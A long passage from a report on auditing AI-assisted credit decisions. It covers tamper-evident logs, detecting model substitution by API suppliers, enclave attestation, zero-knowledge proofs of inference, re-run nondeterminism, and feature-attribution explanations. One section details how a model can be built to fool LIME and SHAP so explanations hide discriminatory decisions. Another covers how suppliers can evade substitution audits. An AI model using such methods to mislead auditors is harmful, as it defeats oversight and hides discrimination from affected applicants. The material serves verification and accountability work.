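A system that answers before saving its record can lose the record in a crash. Suppose the bank's system sends the refusal at 10:41:00.000 and the record reaches the disk 16 milliseconds later. A crash in between would leave the designer with a refusal that the bank has no record of. Moving the logging to a background task doesn't close this gap. The only way to close it is to save the record before answering, which makes every answer slower.

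In *The Acknowledgment Point Is the System*, Beshane (2026) measured the overhead with a prototype called RuntimeGuard-AI V2. It checks each request against a fixed policy, logs the decision and returns a signed receipt. The receipt shows whether the prototype had forced the record to disk, so the calling software can check this before relying on the record. The main test used four parallel threads and 2,048-byte prompts on an Apple M4 Pro, with 20 repetitions of 1,000 requests for each setting.

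| Setting | Median latency | Requests per second |
|---|---|---|
| Policy check only, no record | 0.0009 ms | 1,717,597 |
| Signed record, not forced to disk | 0.14 ms | 27,193 |
| Signed record, data forced to disk | 16.0 ms | 240 |
| Signed record, full synchronisation | 16.0 ms | 244 |

Forcing each record to disk made the system more than a hundred times slower than signing alone. The cryptography was fast by comparison, taking 97 milliseconds in total to build and sign a Merkle tree over 100,000 records.

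Much of the 16 milliseconds was waiting time, because the prototype writes one record at a time to keep records in order, and extra threads have to queue. Median latency rose from about 4 milliseconds with one thread to 32 with eight, while throughput stayed near 243 requests per second.

The choice is easy for the bank. At 240 requests per second, it could log over 20 million decisions a day, and an applicant whose file spends half an hour with an underwriter won't notice a 16-millisecond delay. That rate would be too slow for a company that screens thousands of card payments per second. The company could write several records to disk together, but each customer would then have to wait for the whole group to be written.

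The figures come from one computer, with no network and no AI model running, so they indicate relative overheads rather than what a bank would measure. Beshane's frankness makes them more credible. An earlier paper on RuntimeGuard-AI had reported performance that its released software didn't reproduce, so Beshane rebuilt the system.

### Deleting personal data from a chain

Once the complaint is over, data protection law may require the bank to delete the designer's summary. If the bank just removes record 2, nobody can compute its hash, so no later link can be checked and a lawful deletion looks like tampering.

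To solve this, the bank keeps the text out of the chain. It stores the summary separately in encrypted form and puts only its hash, f_i, into the log. Each link is then h_i = H(f_i || h_(i-1)). When the bank deletes the text, f_i remains, so a checker can still verify every link but can no longer read or confirm what the record contained. Kodathala's gateway does roughly this, clearing the encrypted contents and leaving the row in place.

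Copies of the encrypted text may survive on old backup disks. The bank can make them all unreadable by destroying the encryption key, but only if nobody can recreate it. The recorder that Bindschaedler and colleagues built derives a separate key for each event from one master secret, so an auditor can receive the keys to three events out of a thousand and read nothing else. However, anyone who holds the master secret can derive a destroyed key again. A bank that wants to delete records by destroying keys therefore needs an independent random key for each record.

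The hash that remains can also reveal the data, because anyone who can list the possible values can hash each one and look for a match. A credit score between 300 and 850 has only 551 possible values, and a date of birth within the past century has about 36,500, so a computer can try every value of either almost instantly.

The usual fix is a *salt*, a long random value that the software appends to the text before hashing: f_i = H(r_i || s_i). The bank stores the salt s_i with the text and deletes both together. Without the salt, nobody can test a guess against the remaining hash, so there is a good argument that it no longer identifies anything about the designer.

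Emirdag's draft omits this step. For credit decisions, it requires the operator to redact at least one field and keep a plain SHA-256 hash of the removed value in the signed record, so that authorised people can later confirm the value. But anyone else with the record can guess it. A date of birth redacted this way is barely hidden, and the record cannot be withdrawn once it is in an append-only service. The bank should send such a service only the roots of trees built from salted hashes.

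### Whether the AI Act requires cryptographic logs

Several designers of these systems cite the EU AI Act in support of their designs. Emirdag's draft summarises Article 12 as "tamper-resistant logging". *Audita* (Du and Chen, 2026), which presents a system for assigning responsibility when groups of AI agents cause harm, describes the Act's duty to record events as already in force.

Neither description is accurate. Article 12 requires high-risk systems to "technically allow for the automatic recording of events" relevant to the purposes it lists, but it doesn't mention hashes, signatures, blockchains or resistance to tampering. For uses such as credit scoring, the duty doesn't start until December 2027. Emirdag adds that the draft's legal comparisons are illustrative and are not claims of compliance, but a customer who sees only the label could easily miss this.

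Article 12 requires traceability appropriate to the system's purpose, and a log that any administrator can edit without detection is a poor basis for that. A regulator might therefore accept that logs need some protection, but it would not have to be cryptographic. A bank could instead restrict access, keep separate backups and record every administrator's login. The technical standards on logging may eventually require more, but they are still drafts.

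Some drafts explicitly require audit records to be tamper-evident. Zhao quotes one, an IETF working-group document on agent identity. It binds only those who choose to implement it and creates no legal duty. A supplier who tells a bank that the AI Act requires hash-chained logs is wrong. The better reason to buy them is that the bank may have to convince someone who has no reason to trust it.

### False entries, missing entries and the wrong model

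Even a well-preserved record can be false. If the bank's software logged "two returned payments" when there was one, the chain preserves the mistake. Birkholz and colleagues state that registering a statement proves only that the issuer produced it. According to Bindschaedler and colleagues, once an intruder controls the machine that writes the log, nobody can trust the new entries, although the older ones can still be checked.

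Early registration still gives some protection against lies. On 12 January the bank didn't know that the designer would complain, or about what. It could have registered a false record that day, but it would have had to do so without knowing which lie would help it later.

Omissions are harder to detect, because an event that nobody logged leaves no broken link in the chain. Zhao proves that even outside checkpoints don't help if they cover only the entries the operator chose to submit. He also cites *Hearsay* (2026), in which Dai and colleagues tested software that runs an AI agent and keeps a log about itself. They inserted 28 omissions and fabrications. A hash chain over that log revealed none of them, while a log kept outside the software revealed all 28.

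Numbering the entries exposes a missing record only if that record received a number before it disappeared. Emirdag argues that a gap in the numbers is evidence of suppression even if an attacker controls the recording software. But if the attacker stops the software from creating a record at all, the next record takes the number and there is no gap.

Du and Chen take a more promising approach by requiring every message to cite the earlier messages it acts on. If the underwriter's refusal cites a summary that isn't in the log, the omission is obvious. But nothing would cite a summary that the bank discarded before the underwriter saw it, so the log would still look complete. Their guarantees assume that all influence passes through the recorded channel, and a phone call between two underwriters would break that assumption.

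An intact log also doesn't prove that the named model ran. Beshane's prototype accepts the model's name from the calling software without verifying it. If the bank's engineers installed version 4.1 of the scoring model under the label 4.2, every hash and signature would still be valid. For the hosted language model, the bank can sign only the version name the supplier returned. To check that name, an investigator needs evidence about the computation itself.

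## Proving which model ran and re-running a decision

The bank has only the supplier's word for which version of the language model wrote the designer's summary. Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026) point out in *AI Identity* that a model card, the published documentation for a model, gives no cryptographic guarantee that the deployed model is the one it describes.

A supplier can save money by answering with a cheaper model than the one it bills for. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, call this *model substitution*. The cheaper model may be a smaller one from the same family or a *quantised* copy of the named model, which stores the weights less precisely and so needs less memory. A supplier may also switch models for a harmless reason, such as rerouting requests when a model is overloaded. Either way, the bank's test results for the named model may not apply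 to the answers it gets.

### Detecting a substituted model from its answers

There is good evidence that some unofficial resellers substitute other models for the ones they advertise. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested 24 endpoints (the addresses that receive customers' requests) at three resellers that sell access to well-known models without documenting where they get it. Eleven endpoints failed a fingerprint check, which compares an endpoint's answers to chosen questions with the answers known models give. On a medical exam, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 83.82 percent through Google's own service and about 37 percent through the resellers.

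Zhang and colleagues caution that a fingerprint match is evidence of which model ran but doesn't prove it. Their results also don't show that established suppliers substitute models. A bank that buys directly from a developer should probably worry more about unannounced updates than about fraud.

Cai and colleagues tried the methods available to an ordinary customer, and most failed to detect quantised copies. A classifier trained to tell a model's text from its quantised copy's was right about half the time, no better than guessing. When asked to identify itself, a model gave at most its family and developer, and a hidden instruction could often make it give a false name. Scores on standard tests hardly differed. On a test of general knowledge, for example, Llama 3 70B scored 78.17 percent and its quantised copy scored 77.84 percent.

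A statistical comparison of many answers worked better for large models, but only if the supplier replaced most of the answers. When the supplier replaced 20 percent, the test flagged it about as often as it would an honest supplier. A supplier can also recognise well-known test questions and send only those to the genuine model.

The strongest software method used *log probabilities*, which show the probability the model assigned to each *token* (a word or part of a word) it wrote. Even a quantised copy of the model gives noticeably different values. But the customer needs a copy of the genuine model for comparison, and many suppliers release few log probabilities or none.

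Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026) developed a test called *API-TAIL* that needs only the text of the answers. An honest supplier's choice of settings shifts all its answers a little, whereas occasional substitution produces a few very odd ones. The auditor runs each answer through a copy of the claimed model and computes a score:

z = Σ(s_t − H_t) / √(Σσ_t²)

Here s_t is the surprise at token t, the negative logarithm of the probability that the claimed model gives it. H_t and σ_t² are the average and variance of the surprise at that point in text the model writes itself. To adjust for the supplier's settings, the auditor finds the *temperature*, which controls randomness, at which the scores centre on zero. The auditor then counts the answers with z above 3. The limit was between 5 and 8 in 200, depending on the model and answer length, and a higher count was evidence of substitution.

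Mei and colleagues tried the test on 26 ordinary endpoints that they treated as honest, and none had a false-alarm rate above 6.9 percent. When they simulated a supplier that replaced 10 percent of its answers, audits of 200 requests detected the replacement at least 69 percent of the time in 13 of 16 settings. Each audit cost less than 16 cents in supplier charges.

The test was weakest against the claimed model's immediate predecessor. In one setting with long answers, it detected the older version in at most 7 percent of audits, even when that version produced a quarter of the answers. In 79 percent of audits with short answers and 99 percent with long ones, it also flagged an endpoint that openly adds its own instructions. Both problems matter to the bank, because it mainly needs to detect version changes and its supplier may well add hidden instructions. The auditor also needs the model's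 weights, which the supplier of a proprietary model is unlikely to hand over.

All these tests assess a service over many requests. An auditor's clean test of the supplier in March doesn't show which model wrote the designer's summary on 12 January. Scoring that one summary wouldn't show it either, because endpoints that run the claimed model also produce a few odd answers. The bank needs the supplier's cooperation to get strong evidence about a single answer.

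### Remote attestation step by step

A supplier can cooperate by running the model in an *enclave*, or trusted execution environment. This is a protected area of a processor that isolates a program from the rest of the machine and encrypts its memory. Even the server's administrator is not supposed to be able to read or change what runs there. Some recent Nvidia graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that run most large models, offer this protection.

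The bank could then use remote attestation to check what the enclave is running. With the roles that Birkholz and colleagues define in RFC 9334, the process would work like this:

1. **Measurement:** The supplier's server is the attester. Its hardware hashes the firmware and the software that starts in the enclave. That software then hashes the model's weights as it loads them.
2. **Signed evidence:** The chip signs these hashes with a private key that never leaves it. The signed evidence also contains a public key that the enclave has just created.
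3. **Appraisal:** A verifier checks the signature against the chip maker's certificate. It compares the hashes with reference values for the approved software and the model version that the bank tested, then issues an attestation result.
4. **Decision:** The bank is the relying party. It applies its own policy to the result, for instance by rejecting firmware with known flaws. If it is satisfied, it encrypts the designer's statements with the enclave's public key and sends them.

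The public key in step 2 stops the supplier from showing valid evidence from one server while another server answers the request. Birkholz and colleagues therefore require evidence to be securely tied to the environment it describes. The evidence should also be recent, because a server that ran the right software last week may not be running it now.

A supplier can pass its evidence along in two ways. In the *passport model*, the supplier gets a result from a verifier and shows it to its customers. In the *background-check model*, the supplier sends its evidence to a customer, such as a bank, which forwards it to a verifier. A bank that doubts its supplier should prefer the background-check model, because it can then choose the verifier itself.

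The reference values can be a weak point, since somebody has to tell the verifier which hash belongs to which model version. If the supplier is the only source, the bank can confirm that the same weights ran each time, but not that they are the weights described in the supplier's test report.

### Attesting a single answer

These four steps show what the server loaded, but not which answer it gave to which request. *Laminator*, a system by Duddu, Järvinen and colleagues (2024), addresses this by running the model in an enclave and signing the hashes of the model, h(M), the input, h(I), and the output, h(O), together. The signature shows that this model produced this output from this input, so the supplier cannot later substitute a different output or deny that the answer belonged to the request.

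Laminator can also attest which data and settings developers used to train a model, properties of the training data such as the ratio of men to women, and the model's accuracy on a test set. An auditor can link these attestations through the model's hash. For example, one attestation could show that version 4.2 of the bank's scoring model gave the designer a score of 571, and another could show how accurate version 4.2 was on a test set that an outside body had certified.

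Duddu and colleagues tested six small models, with between 12,290 and 14.7 million weights, on Intel's enclave technology. One task was to predict people's income from census data, which is much closer to credit scoring than to summarising bank statements. They expected hashing and signing to add little overhead to most tasks. Single predictions were the exception, presumably because a small model makes one so quickly that the extra work is a large share of the total.

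Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025) applied the idea to a language model in *Attestable Audits*. The developer and an auditor each load encrypted material into an enclave, so the auditor doesn't see the weights and the developer doesn't see the test questions. The enclave runs the test and signs the result together with hashes of the model, test code and questions. The signed result goes into a public log. Customers send their prompts to an enclave that stops if the model's hash differs from the audited one. Each answer comes with a signed record linking the model, prompt, answer and audit result. This largely solves the problem of reference values, because the hash belongs to a model that an outsider tested.

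The prototype was slow and expensive because Amazon's enclaves ran on ordinary processors, not GPUs. Generating 100,000 tokens with a quantised Llama 3.1 8B cost $5.80, about 48 times the 12 cents it cost on a GPU without an enclave. The same work cost $2.61 on an ordinary processor without an enclave, so the enclave only roughly doubled the price.

At 1.84 tokens per second, a 250-token summary would take over two minutes, compared with just over a second on the GPU. It would cost less than two cents, which is affordable for a loan decision, although reading six months of statements would take longer and cost more. The loss of quality may be a bigger problem, since the quantised model in the enclave answered 51.4 percent of general-knowledge questions correctly, compared with 58.9 percent for the full version on the GPU.

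GPU enclaves are much faster. Cai and colleagues ran Llama 3 8B on an Nvidia H100. With 64 simultaneous requests, they measured 971 tokens per second without the protection and 943 with it, a loss of less than 3 percent. With one request at a time, the loss was 15 percent. These figures don't include signing each answer. Schnabl and colleagues noted in 2025 that the technology didn't support models spread over several GPUs, which would have excluded the largest hosted models.

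### Physical attacks on enclaves

Enclaves are supposed to protect a program even from someone who controls the machine. Two attacks disclosed in 2025, TEE.fail and Battering RAM, weakened that protection. *TEE Anchor* (2026) explains that both extract secrets from enclaves using hardware attached to the machine's memory. A complete fix requires changes to the processor. An attacker who obtained the secret key that signs the evidence could forge attestations for a model that never ran.

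The attacks require physical access, so *TEE Anchor* considers machines in guarded data centres better protected. Guards can help keep outsiders away, but in a substitution case the suspect is the supplier, which controls the guards if it owns the data centre. The evidence is stronger if the supplier rents its servers from a separate cloud company whose staff have no reason to help it cheat. Birkholz and colleagues make the related suggestion of trusting only particular devices in secure premises instead of every device from the same manufacturer.

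### Zero-knowledge proofs of inference

A *zero-knowledge proof* lets someone verify that a statement is true without seeing the secret data behind it. For a language model, the statement is that a particular set of weights produced a given output. The proof needs no special hardware, and even a supplier with full control of its servers can't feasibly forge one.

*NanoZK* (2026) describes how this can work. The supplier publishes a *commitment* to the weights, a short value that fixes them without revealing them. It runs the model, hashes the values each layer passes to the next, and produces a separate proof of each layer's computation. The verifier checks these proofs and the hashes that link them, and compares the commitment with the one for the announced model. The output, the commitment and the hashes are public, but the weights and the input stay secret. For the designer's summary,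 the bank would also have to tie the proof to its own prompt, since otherwise the proof would show only that the model produced the summary from some input.

Producing the proofs takes a lot of computation. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) measured an established system, zkLLM, on a model with 7 billion weights. *DiFR* (2025) gives earlier figures for zkLLM on a larger model and for a general-purpose system by Chen and colleagues. The most recent times come from *zkLLMPoT* (2026), a system designed to prove how a developer trained a model. Its check includes running the model over a text, so its times only suggest how long proving an answer might take.

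| System | Weights in the model | What the proof covers | Proving time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | 7 billion | One token | 2,646 seconds |
| zkLLM | 7 billion | One inference | 388 seconds |
| zkLLM | 13 billion | One pass through the model | 803 seconds |
| *zkLLMPoT* | 0.125 billion | A 512-token text | 15.7 seconds |
| *zkLLMPoT* | 1 to 2 billion | A 512-token text | 41 to 59 seconds |
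| *zkLLMPoT* | 13 billion | A 512-token text | 130.6 seconds |

Checking a proof is much faster than making one. For the 7-billion-weight model, zkLLM's proof was 183 kilobytes and took 2.36 seconds to verify.

Proving time grows more slowly than model size. In *zkLLMPoT*, proving took only 8.3 times as long for a model 104 times as large. Text length may be a bigger obstacle, because part of the computation compares every token with the others, so doubling the text roughly quadruples that part. Six months of bank statements would be far longer than 512 tokens.

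The model also writes its answer one token at a time. *DiFR* cites an estimate that proving a 2,000-token answer from the 13-billion-weight model would take about 18 days. The estimate assumes a separate proof for every token, so proving the finished text in a single pass could be much faster.

*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* also proposes a check that needs less computation. The supplier commits to all the intermediate values in a Merkle tree, which takes 5.8 milliseconds, and then reveals only those on one path through the network. The bank can check them in about 12 milliseconds. But the proof is 3.4 megabytes and reveals some of the weights. A single check also covers only part of the computation, so it could miss a fault elsewhere.

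| | Enclave | Full zero-knowledge proof |
|---|---|---|
| What the bank has to trust | The chip maker, the software in the enclave and the people with access to the machine | The mathematics and the proof software |
| Cost | Under 3 percent of throughput on a busy GPU; about 48 times the GPU price in Amazon's enclave | From about 16 seconds to several minutes for a short text |
| Largest language model in these tests | 8 billion weights | 13 billion weights |

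Enclaves are currently the only practical choice for the bank's language model, despite the physical attacks. Zero-knowledge proofs look more promising for the scoring model, which is much smaller. The bank could use one to show the designer's lawyer that the committed model gave a score of 571, without revealing the model.

The two methods also differ in what they show about time. An enclave can sign its record when the model runs. A supplier that kept the weights and the prompt could make a zero-knowledge proof months later, but the proof would show only that the model gives this answer to this input, not that anybody ran it on 12 January.

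### Why the same input can give different answers

Without an attestation or a proof, the bank can still run the same request again and compare the results. This works well for the scoring model but is difficult for a language model.

One reason a re-run can give a different answer is *sampling*, which is deliberate. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the software normally picks one at random, choosing more likely tokens more often. At temperature zero, the software always picks the most likely token, so the same request should give the same answer every time.

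Running the same model again on the same input often doesn't give the same output. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, which the AI company Thinking Machines published in September 2025, explains why. Computers round numbers as they calculate, so the order of additions can change the result. Suppose a computer keeps only three significant digits. If it adds 4 to 1,000, it rounds 1,004 back to 1,000, and adding another 4 still gives 1,000. If it adds the two 4s first and then adds the 8 to 1,000, it rounds 1,008 to 1,010.

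The order changes because servers process several customers' requests together in a *batch*. The batch size depends on how busy the server is, and the software splits up its additions differently for different batch sizes. The resulting differences in the sums are tiny, but if two tokens are almost equally likely, they can change which one ranks first, and every later token then follows from a different text. The designer's summary could therefore depend partly on how many other customers were using the service at 10:03.

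Thinking Machines sent the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to a large Qwen model 1,000 times at temperature zero. It got 80 different answers, and the most common one appeared only 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. From the next token, 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 gave it as "New York City".

The company then rewrote the relevant calculations so that they didn't depend on batch size, and all 1,000 answers were identical. In a test with a smaller model, 1,000 answers took 42 seconds with an improved version of the new calculations, compared with 26 seconds with the standard software. A bank can't make this change on a supplier's servers, but it could ask for it in its contract or make it on a model it runs itself.

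The serving software can also change a model's answers. In *The Silent Hyperparameter*, Pape, Evertz and Schönherr (2026) ran the same models with six different programs at temperature zero, one request at a time. One model got 78.47 percent of 1,319 maths problems right with the reference program and 61.87 percent with Ollama, and its answers differed on more than 360 of the problems. Pape and colleagues traced such differences partly to default settings and partly to small numerical errors. For a faithful re-run, the record should therefore identify the serving software and its version, as well as the model's version name and the temperature.

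Cai and colleagues found the same problem with commercial services. They sent 100 requests to several suppliers, always taking the most likely token, and compared the answers with those from their own copies of the models, and none matched exactly.

### Checking an answer without reproducing it

Because honest re-runs can differ, several methods check whether a recorded answer is plausible for a model instead of trying to produce it again. The checker feeds the recorded text into a reference copy of the model and looks at the probability of each token. "New York City" appeared in only 8 of the 1,000 answers about Feynman, so comparing whole texts would probably show a mismatch. But a small rounding difference can decide between two continuations only if the model gives them nearly equal probability, so either is plausible. API-TAIL takes this approach by scoring how surprising an answer is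 under the claimed model.

If the supplier helps, a checker can also compare the model's internal values, which *DiFR* calls activation-based validation. The supplier must save a compact record of these values when the model runs, and the checker recomputes them from the same text and accepts small differences. This can give stronger evidence about one answer than the text alone, but whoever repeats the calculation needs the model's weights.

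Allowing for small differences always creates some room for cheating, because a checker that accepts every difference hardware alone might cause may also accept a very similar model. API-TAIL's trouble with the previous version of a model shows that this is a practical problem.

### Retired models and lost versions

Any form of re-running requires somebody to still have the model. Suppliers regularly replace hosted models, and a complaint may arrive after the supplier has withdrawn the version named in the log. The bank then can't run the model, even though it has the exact name. The supplier may have kept the weights, but it has no duty to run them for the bank unless the contract requires it.

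A company can also shut down. By the time Zhang and colleagues wrote up their study, 4 of the 17 resellers they had identified had stopped operating. Serving software can be lost too. In January 2026, Pape and colleagues counted 200 programs and services for running language models, and 44 had received no updates to their main code for six months. People can usually still download old open-source code, but it may not work with newer hardware.

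The bank has the best chance of re-running a decision if it keeps its own copy of the model. For the scoring model, it should keep every released version, the program that prepares the inputs, and the software libraries both depend on. For a language model, it could choose one with downloadable weights and store those too. A model with 8 billion weights takes up about 16 gigabytes at the usual 16-bit precision, so storing it costs little.

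If the bank prefers a proprietary model, it could negotiate access to old versions for as long as it expects complaints. A cheaper option is to ask for notice before the supplier retires a version, so that the bank can re-run the requests behind any open complaints. Notice wouldn't help the designer if the supplier retired the version in February, before the complaint arrived. In such cases, a signed record from the time of the decision is much more useful than a right to re-run.

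### Re-running the designer's application

The bank saved the inputs and version 4.2 of the scoring model, which involves no sampling, so a re-run should give 571. If it does, the logged score is consistent with the logged inputs and version. A match doesn't prove that version 4.2 ran, because 4.1 might also give 571, but the bank can run 4.1 to check. A match also doesn't show that the bank ran the model only once on 12 January or that the underwriter saw this result.

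If the re-run gives 640, the record is wrong or incomplete, because rounding can't account for 69 points. Somebody may have changed the saved inputs, or engineers may have installed another version under the label 4.2. The program that prepares the inputs may also have changed since January. The bank can test these possibilities one at a time. For example, if version 4.1 gives exactly 571, a wrong label is the most likely explanation.

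A word-for-word match between the summaries would be strong evidence that the same model or a very similar one wrote them, since an unrelated model is unlikely to produce the same half-page by chance. A difference in wording would be only weak evidence of a different model, so the bank should repeat the request many times and compare the facts in the summaries.

Suppose the statements contained a note that the bank had reversed one of the returned payments, and the original summary left it out. If 98 of 100 re-runs also leave it out, the omission is typical of this model with this prompt. If all 100 include it, the bank should suspect that something differed in January, such as the model version, the hidden instructions or the documents. If 30 include it, chance probably played a part. The same request could easily have shown the underwriter the note, which would be an uncomfortable finding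 for the bank even though every record was accurate.

Proof that the right model ran doesn't show that the decision was right. An enclave signs a misleading summary the same way it signs a good one. Otsuka and colleagues similarly point out that a credential can verify what an AI agent is but can't guarantee what it will do.

The scoring model has the same limitation. If its inputs included a payment that the bank had returned by mistake, the correct version will still give 571 every time the bank runs it. To find out how much the mistake lowered the score, the bank has to correct the input and run the model again.

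## Explanations of a model's output as evidence

Suppose the bank corrects the mistaken returned payment and runs version 4.2 of the scoring model again, and the score rises from 571 to 588. The mistake therefore lowered the designer's score by 17 points. But the designer also asked why the score was so low, and 588 is still below the cut-off of 600. The bank has to explain the score to answer that question, and the common methods of doing so can give different answers.

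### Dividing a score among the inputs

A *feature attribution* gives each input to a model (a "feature") a number for how far it raised or lowered the output. The best-known kind uses *Shapley values*, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 to divide the winnings of a game among players who had contributed unequally. In 2017 Lundberg and Lee turned the idea into SHAP, a method for explaining models. The inputs take the place of the players, and the amount to divide is the gap between the applicant's score and the average score of a reference group. Input i receives:

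φ_i = Σ_S [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum covers every group S of inputs that leaves out i, and n is the total number of inputs. v(S) is the model's average output when the inputs in S have the applicant's values and the others have values from the reference group. The second bracket is therefore the change in output when input i switches to the applicant's value. The first bracket weights these changes so that φ_i is the average change over every possible order of switching the inputs.

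The order matters because inputs can interact. For example, a model that multiplies two inputs outputs 40 for an applicant with the values 5 and 8, and 6 for a single reference applicant with the values 3 and 2, which leaves 34 points to divide between the inputs. If the first input switches from the reference value to the applicant's value first, the output rises by 4, from 6 to 10. If it switches second, the output rises by 16, from 24 to 40. The first input's Shapley value is the average, 10, and the second input gets the other 24.

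The contributions always add up to the whole gap. If the bank's average applicant scores 655, the values for the designer's two hundred inputs add up to minus 84. Two hundred inputs form about 10^60 groups, far too many to try. The software therefore uses a shortcut for decision trees and usually estimates the values for other models from a sample.

LIME, another widely used method, makes many altered copies of an application, runs them through the model and fits a simple weighted sum to the results. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, write this as a search for the simple model g that minimises:

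Σ π(x') [f(x') − g(x')]² + Ω(g)

Here f is the bank's model and x' is an altered copy. The function π gives more weight to copies that resemble the real application, and Ω penalizes complexity. The weights in g are the explanation.

A *counterfactual explanation* describes a change to the input that would have changed the decision. For the designer, it might be that with no returned payments, the score would have been 612 and the application would not have gone to an underwriter. The EU Court of Justice suggested something similar in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. Counterfactuals have a clear advantage as evidence because anyone with the saved model can check the claim by running the altered application.

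### One refusal with two main reasons

Suppose a lender calculates risk as 2a + b, where a is the number of returned payments in the past year and b is the number of recent credit applications, and refuses anyone with a risk above 8. An applicant with five returned payments and eight credit applications has a risk of 18, so the lender refuses them. In a weighted sum like this, an input's Shapley value is its weight times the difference between the applicant's value and the reference group's average.

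| Reference group | Average a and b | Contribution of returned payments | Contribution of credit applications |
|---|---|---|---|
| All applicants | 3 and 2 | 2 × (5 − 3) = 4 | 8 − 2 = 6 |
| Applicants who narrowly passed | 1 and 5 | 2 × (5 − 1) = 8 | 8 − 5 = 3 |

This applicant's main problem is the number of credit applications when compared with all applicants, but returned payments when compared with those who narrowly passed. The model and the applicant are the same in both rows.

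American law allows both comparisons. The official commentary to Regulation B, CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, lets a lender choose as its reasons the factors on which the applicant's points fell furthest below the average, either for all applicants or for those whose total was at or slightly above the pass mark. The lender may also use any other method with results substantially similar to either. With only two inputs, the lender would probably list both. The designer's bank has two hundred inputs and would probably list no more than four, so the choice of comparison could determine whether the notice mentions returned payments.

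The comparison with applicants who narrowly passed is probably more useful to a refused applicant who wants a loan next time, because it shows how they differed from people who got a loan. The average for all applicants includes other people the lender refused.

Counterfactuals involve a similar choice. This applicant would have passed with no returned payments and the same eight credit applications, or with one returned payment and six credit applications. The first version is closer to the real application if the software adds up the changes (5 against 6), but the second is closer if it measures straight-line distance (about 4.5 against 5). Both counterfactuals are true of the model, but the applicant would take different advice from each.

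### Disagreement between methods

Explanations of real models conflict in the same way. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and financial companies. Of these, 21 had often seen explanation methods give conflicting results for the same prediction. One had seen a bankruptcy count towards a loan refusal under one method and against it under another.

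The researchers then compared six methods on four datasets. Their simplest measure is the share of the top k features that two explanations, A and B, have in common:

feature agreement = |top_k(A) ∩ top_k(B)| / k

If two methods each list five main reasons and three are on both lists, the agreement is 0.6. Stricter versions of this measure count a shared reason only if it has the same position on both lists, or if it pushes the result in the same direction in both.

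Krishna and colleagues trained a neural network on a dataset of 4,937 criminal defendants, with seven inputs each, whom a tool called COMPAS had rated by their risk of reoffending. They then compared the 15 possible pairs of explanation methods. For 10 of the pairs, the rankings of the inputs were negatively correlated for some defendants, meaning that what one method ranked high the other tended to rank low. Disagreement was generally stronger on a dataset of 1,000 German loan applicants with twenty inputs each. For images, however, LIME and a version of SHAP had a rank correlation of about 0.9, where 1 means identical rankings.

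Two conflicting explanations can both be correct if they measure different things. Some methods measure how much the output would change if one input changed slightly. In the small lender's formula, an extra returned payment always adds twice as much risk as an extra credit application, so these methods would rank returned payments first whatever the reference group. Credit applications could still account for more of this applicant's distance from the average. The explanation becomes misleading when the lender leaves out the comparison and writes only "main reason".

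Krishna and colleagues also showed pairs of conflicting explanations to researchers and data scientists and asked which they would rely on. In 86 percent of the responses, people used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or didn't know how to resolve the conflict. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that explanation methods agree more. This training might make the bank's letters more consistent, but two methods can agree and both be wrong about what drove the score.

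### Models built to mislead explanations

LIME and SHAP both run altered applications through the model, and many of these don't look like real ones. They might describe a 20-year-old with thirty years in the same job, for example. Slack and colleagues showed how a dishonest lender could exploit this with a model in two parts:

e(x) = f(x) if x looks like a real application, and ψ(x) otherwise

A separate classifier learns to tell real applications from altered copies. The discriminatory model f handles the real applications and the harmless model ψ handles the copies, so the explanation mostly describes ψ.

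In the test most relevant to the bank, f sorted German loan applicants into good and bad risks by gender alone, while ψ used loan payments as a share of income. LIME ranked this share as the most important feature for 91 percent of the test applicants. The table shows how often the disguise worked on each dataset, and how often the version built to fool SHAP made the same prediction as the openly discriminatory model.

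| Dataset | Real basis of the predictions | Disguise worked under LIME | Disguise worked under SHAP | Predictions kept in the SHAP version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German loan applicants | Gender | 91% | 85% | 80% |
| COMPAS defendants | Race | 100% | 84% | 91% |
| Crime rates in US communities | Share of white residents | 100% | 100% | 75% |

The last column shows a limitation of the attack, because the lender had to give up some of its discrimination to hide the rest from SHAP. The versions built to fool LIME kept every prediction. SHAP was harder to fool when ψ used two irrelevant inputs, and on the COMPAS data the attack then moved race out of first place in only 67 percent of cases. Slack and colleagues attribute this to SHAP's rule that contributions must add up to the whole gap, which tends to spread them over several inputs.

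These models were deliberately extreme. If a lender decided purely by gender, its approval rates would reveal this, whatever LIME reported. The experiment shows that an innocent-looking explanation cannot rule out discrimination, but it doesn't show that lenders disguise their models. An investigator who can open the model file has a good chance of finding the two parts. Researchers have also worked on methods that are harder to fool, for example in *SHLIME* (2025).

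### Explanations from a party to the dispute

Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022), in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, argue that ordinary technical choices give a bank enough freedom to produce a convenient explanation without building a deceptive model. They contrast cooperative settings, such as engineers looking for a fault in their own model, with adversarial ones, such as a bank answering an applicant it has refused. The engineers want the most informative explanation, while the bank has an interest in one that the applicant will find hard to challenge.

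The bank can choose the explanation method, its settings, the reference data and, within limits, the model itself. Bordt and colleagues tested how much these choices matter. For one person in an income dataset, SHAP gave heavy weight to the first of twelve inputs, while a counterfactual method ranked the ninth highest. In the German loan data, they found more than 100 different counterfactuals for each applicant. Fewer than half of the counterfactuals that worked for a model built from decision trees also worked for a simpler statistical model that had reached the same decision.

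In one worrying example, a model classified breast tumours with 96 percent accuracy. Researchers then trained the same kind of model on random labels, so that it could learn nothing useful, and the SHAP explanations for the two models were hard to tell apart. A plausible explanation is therefore weak evidence that a model has learned anything useful.

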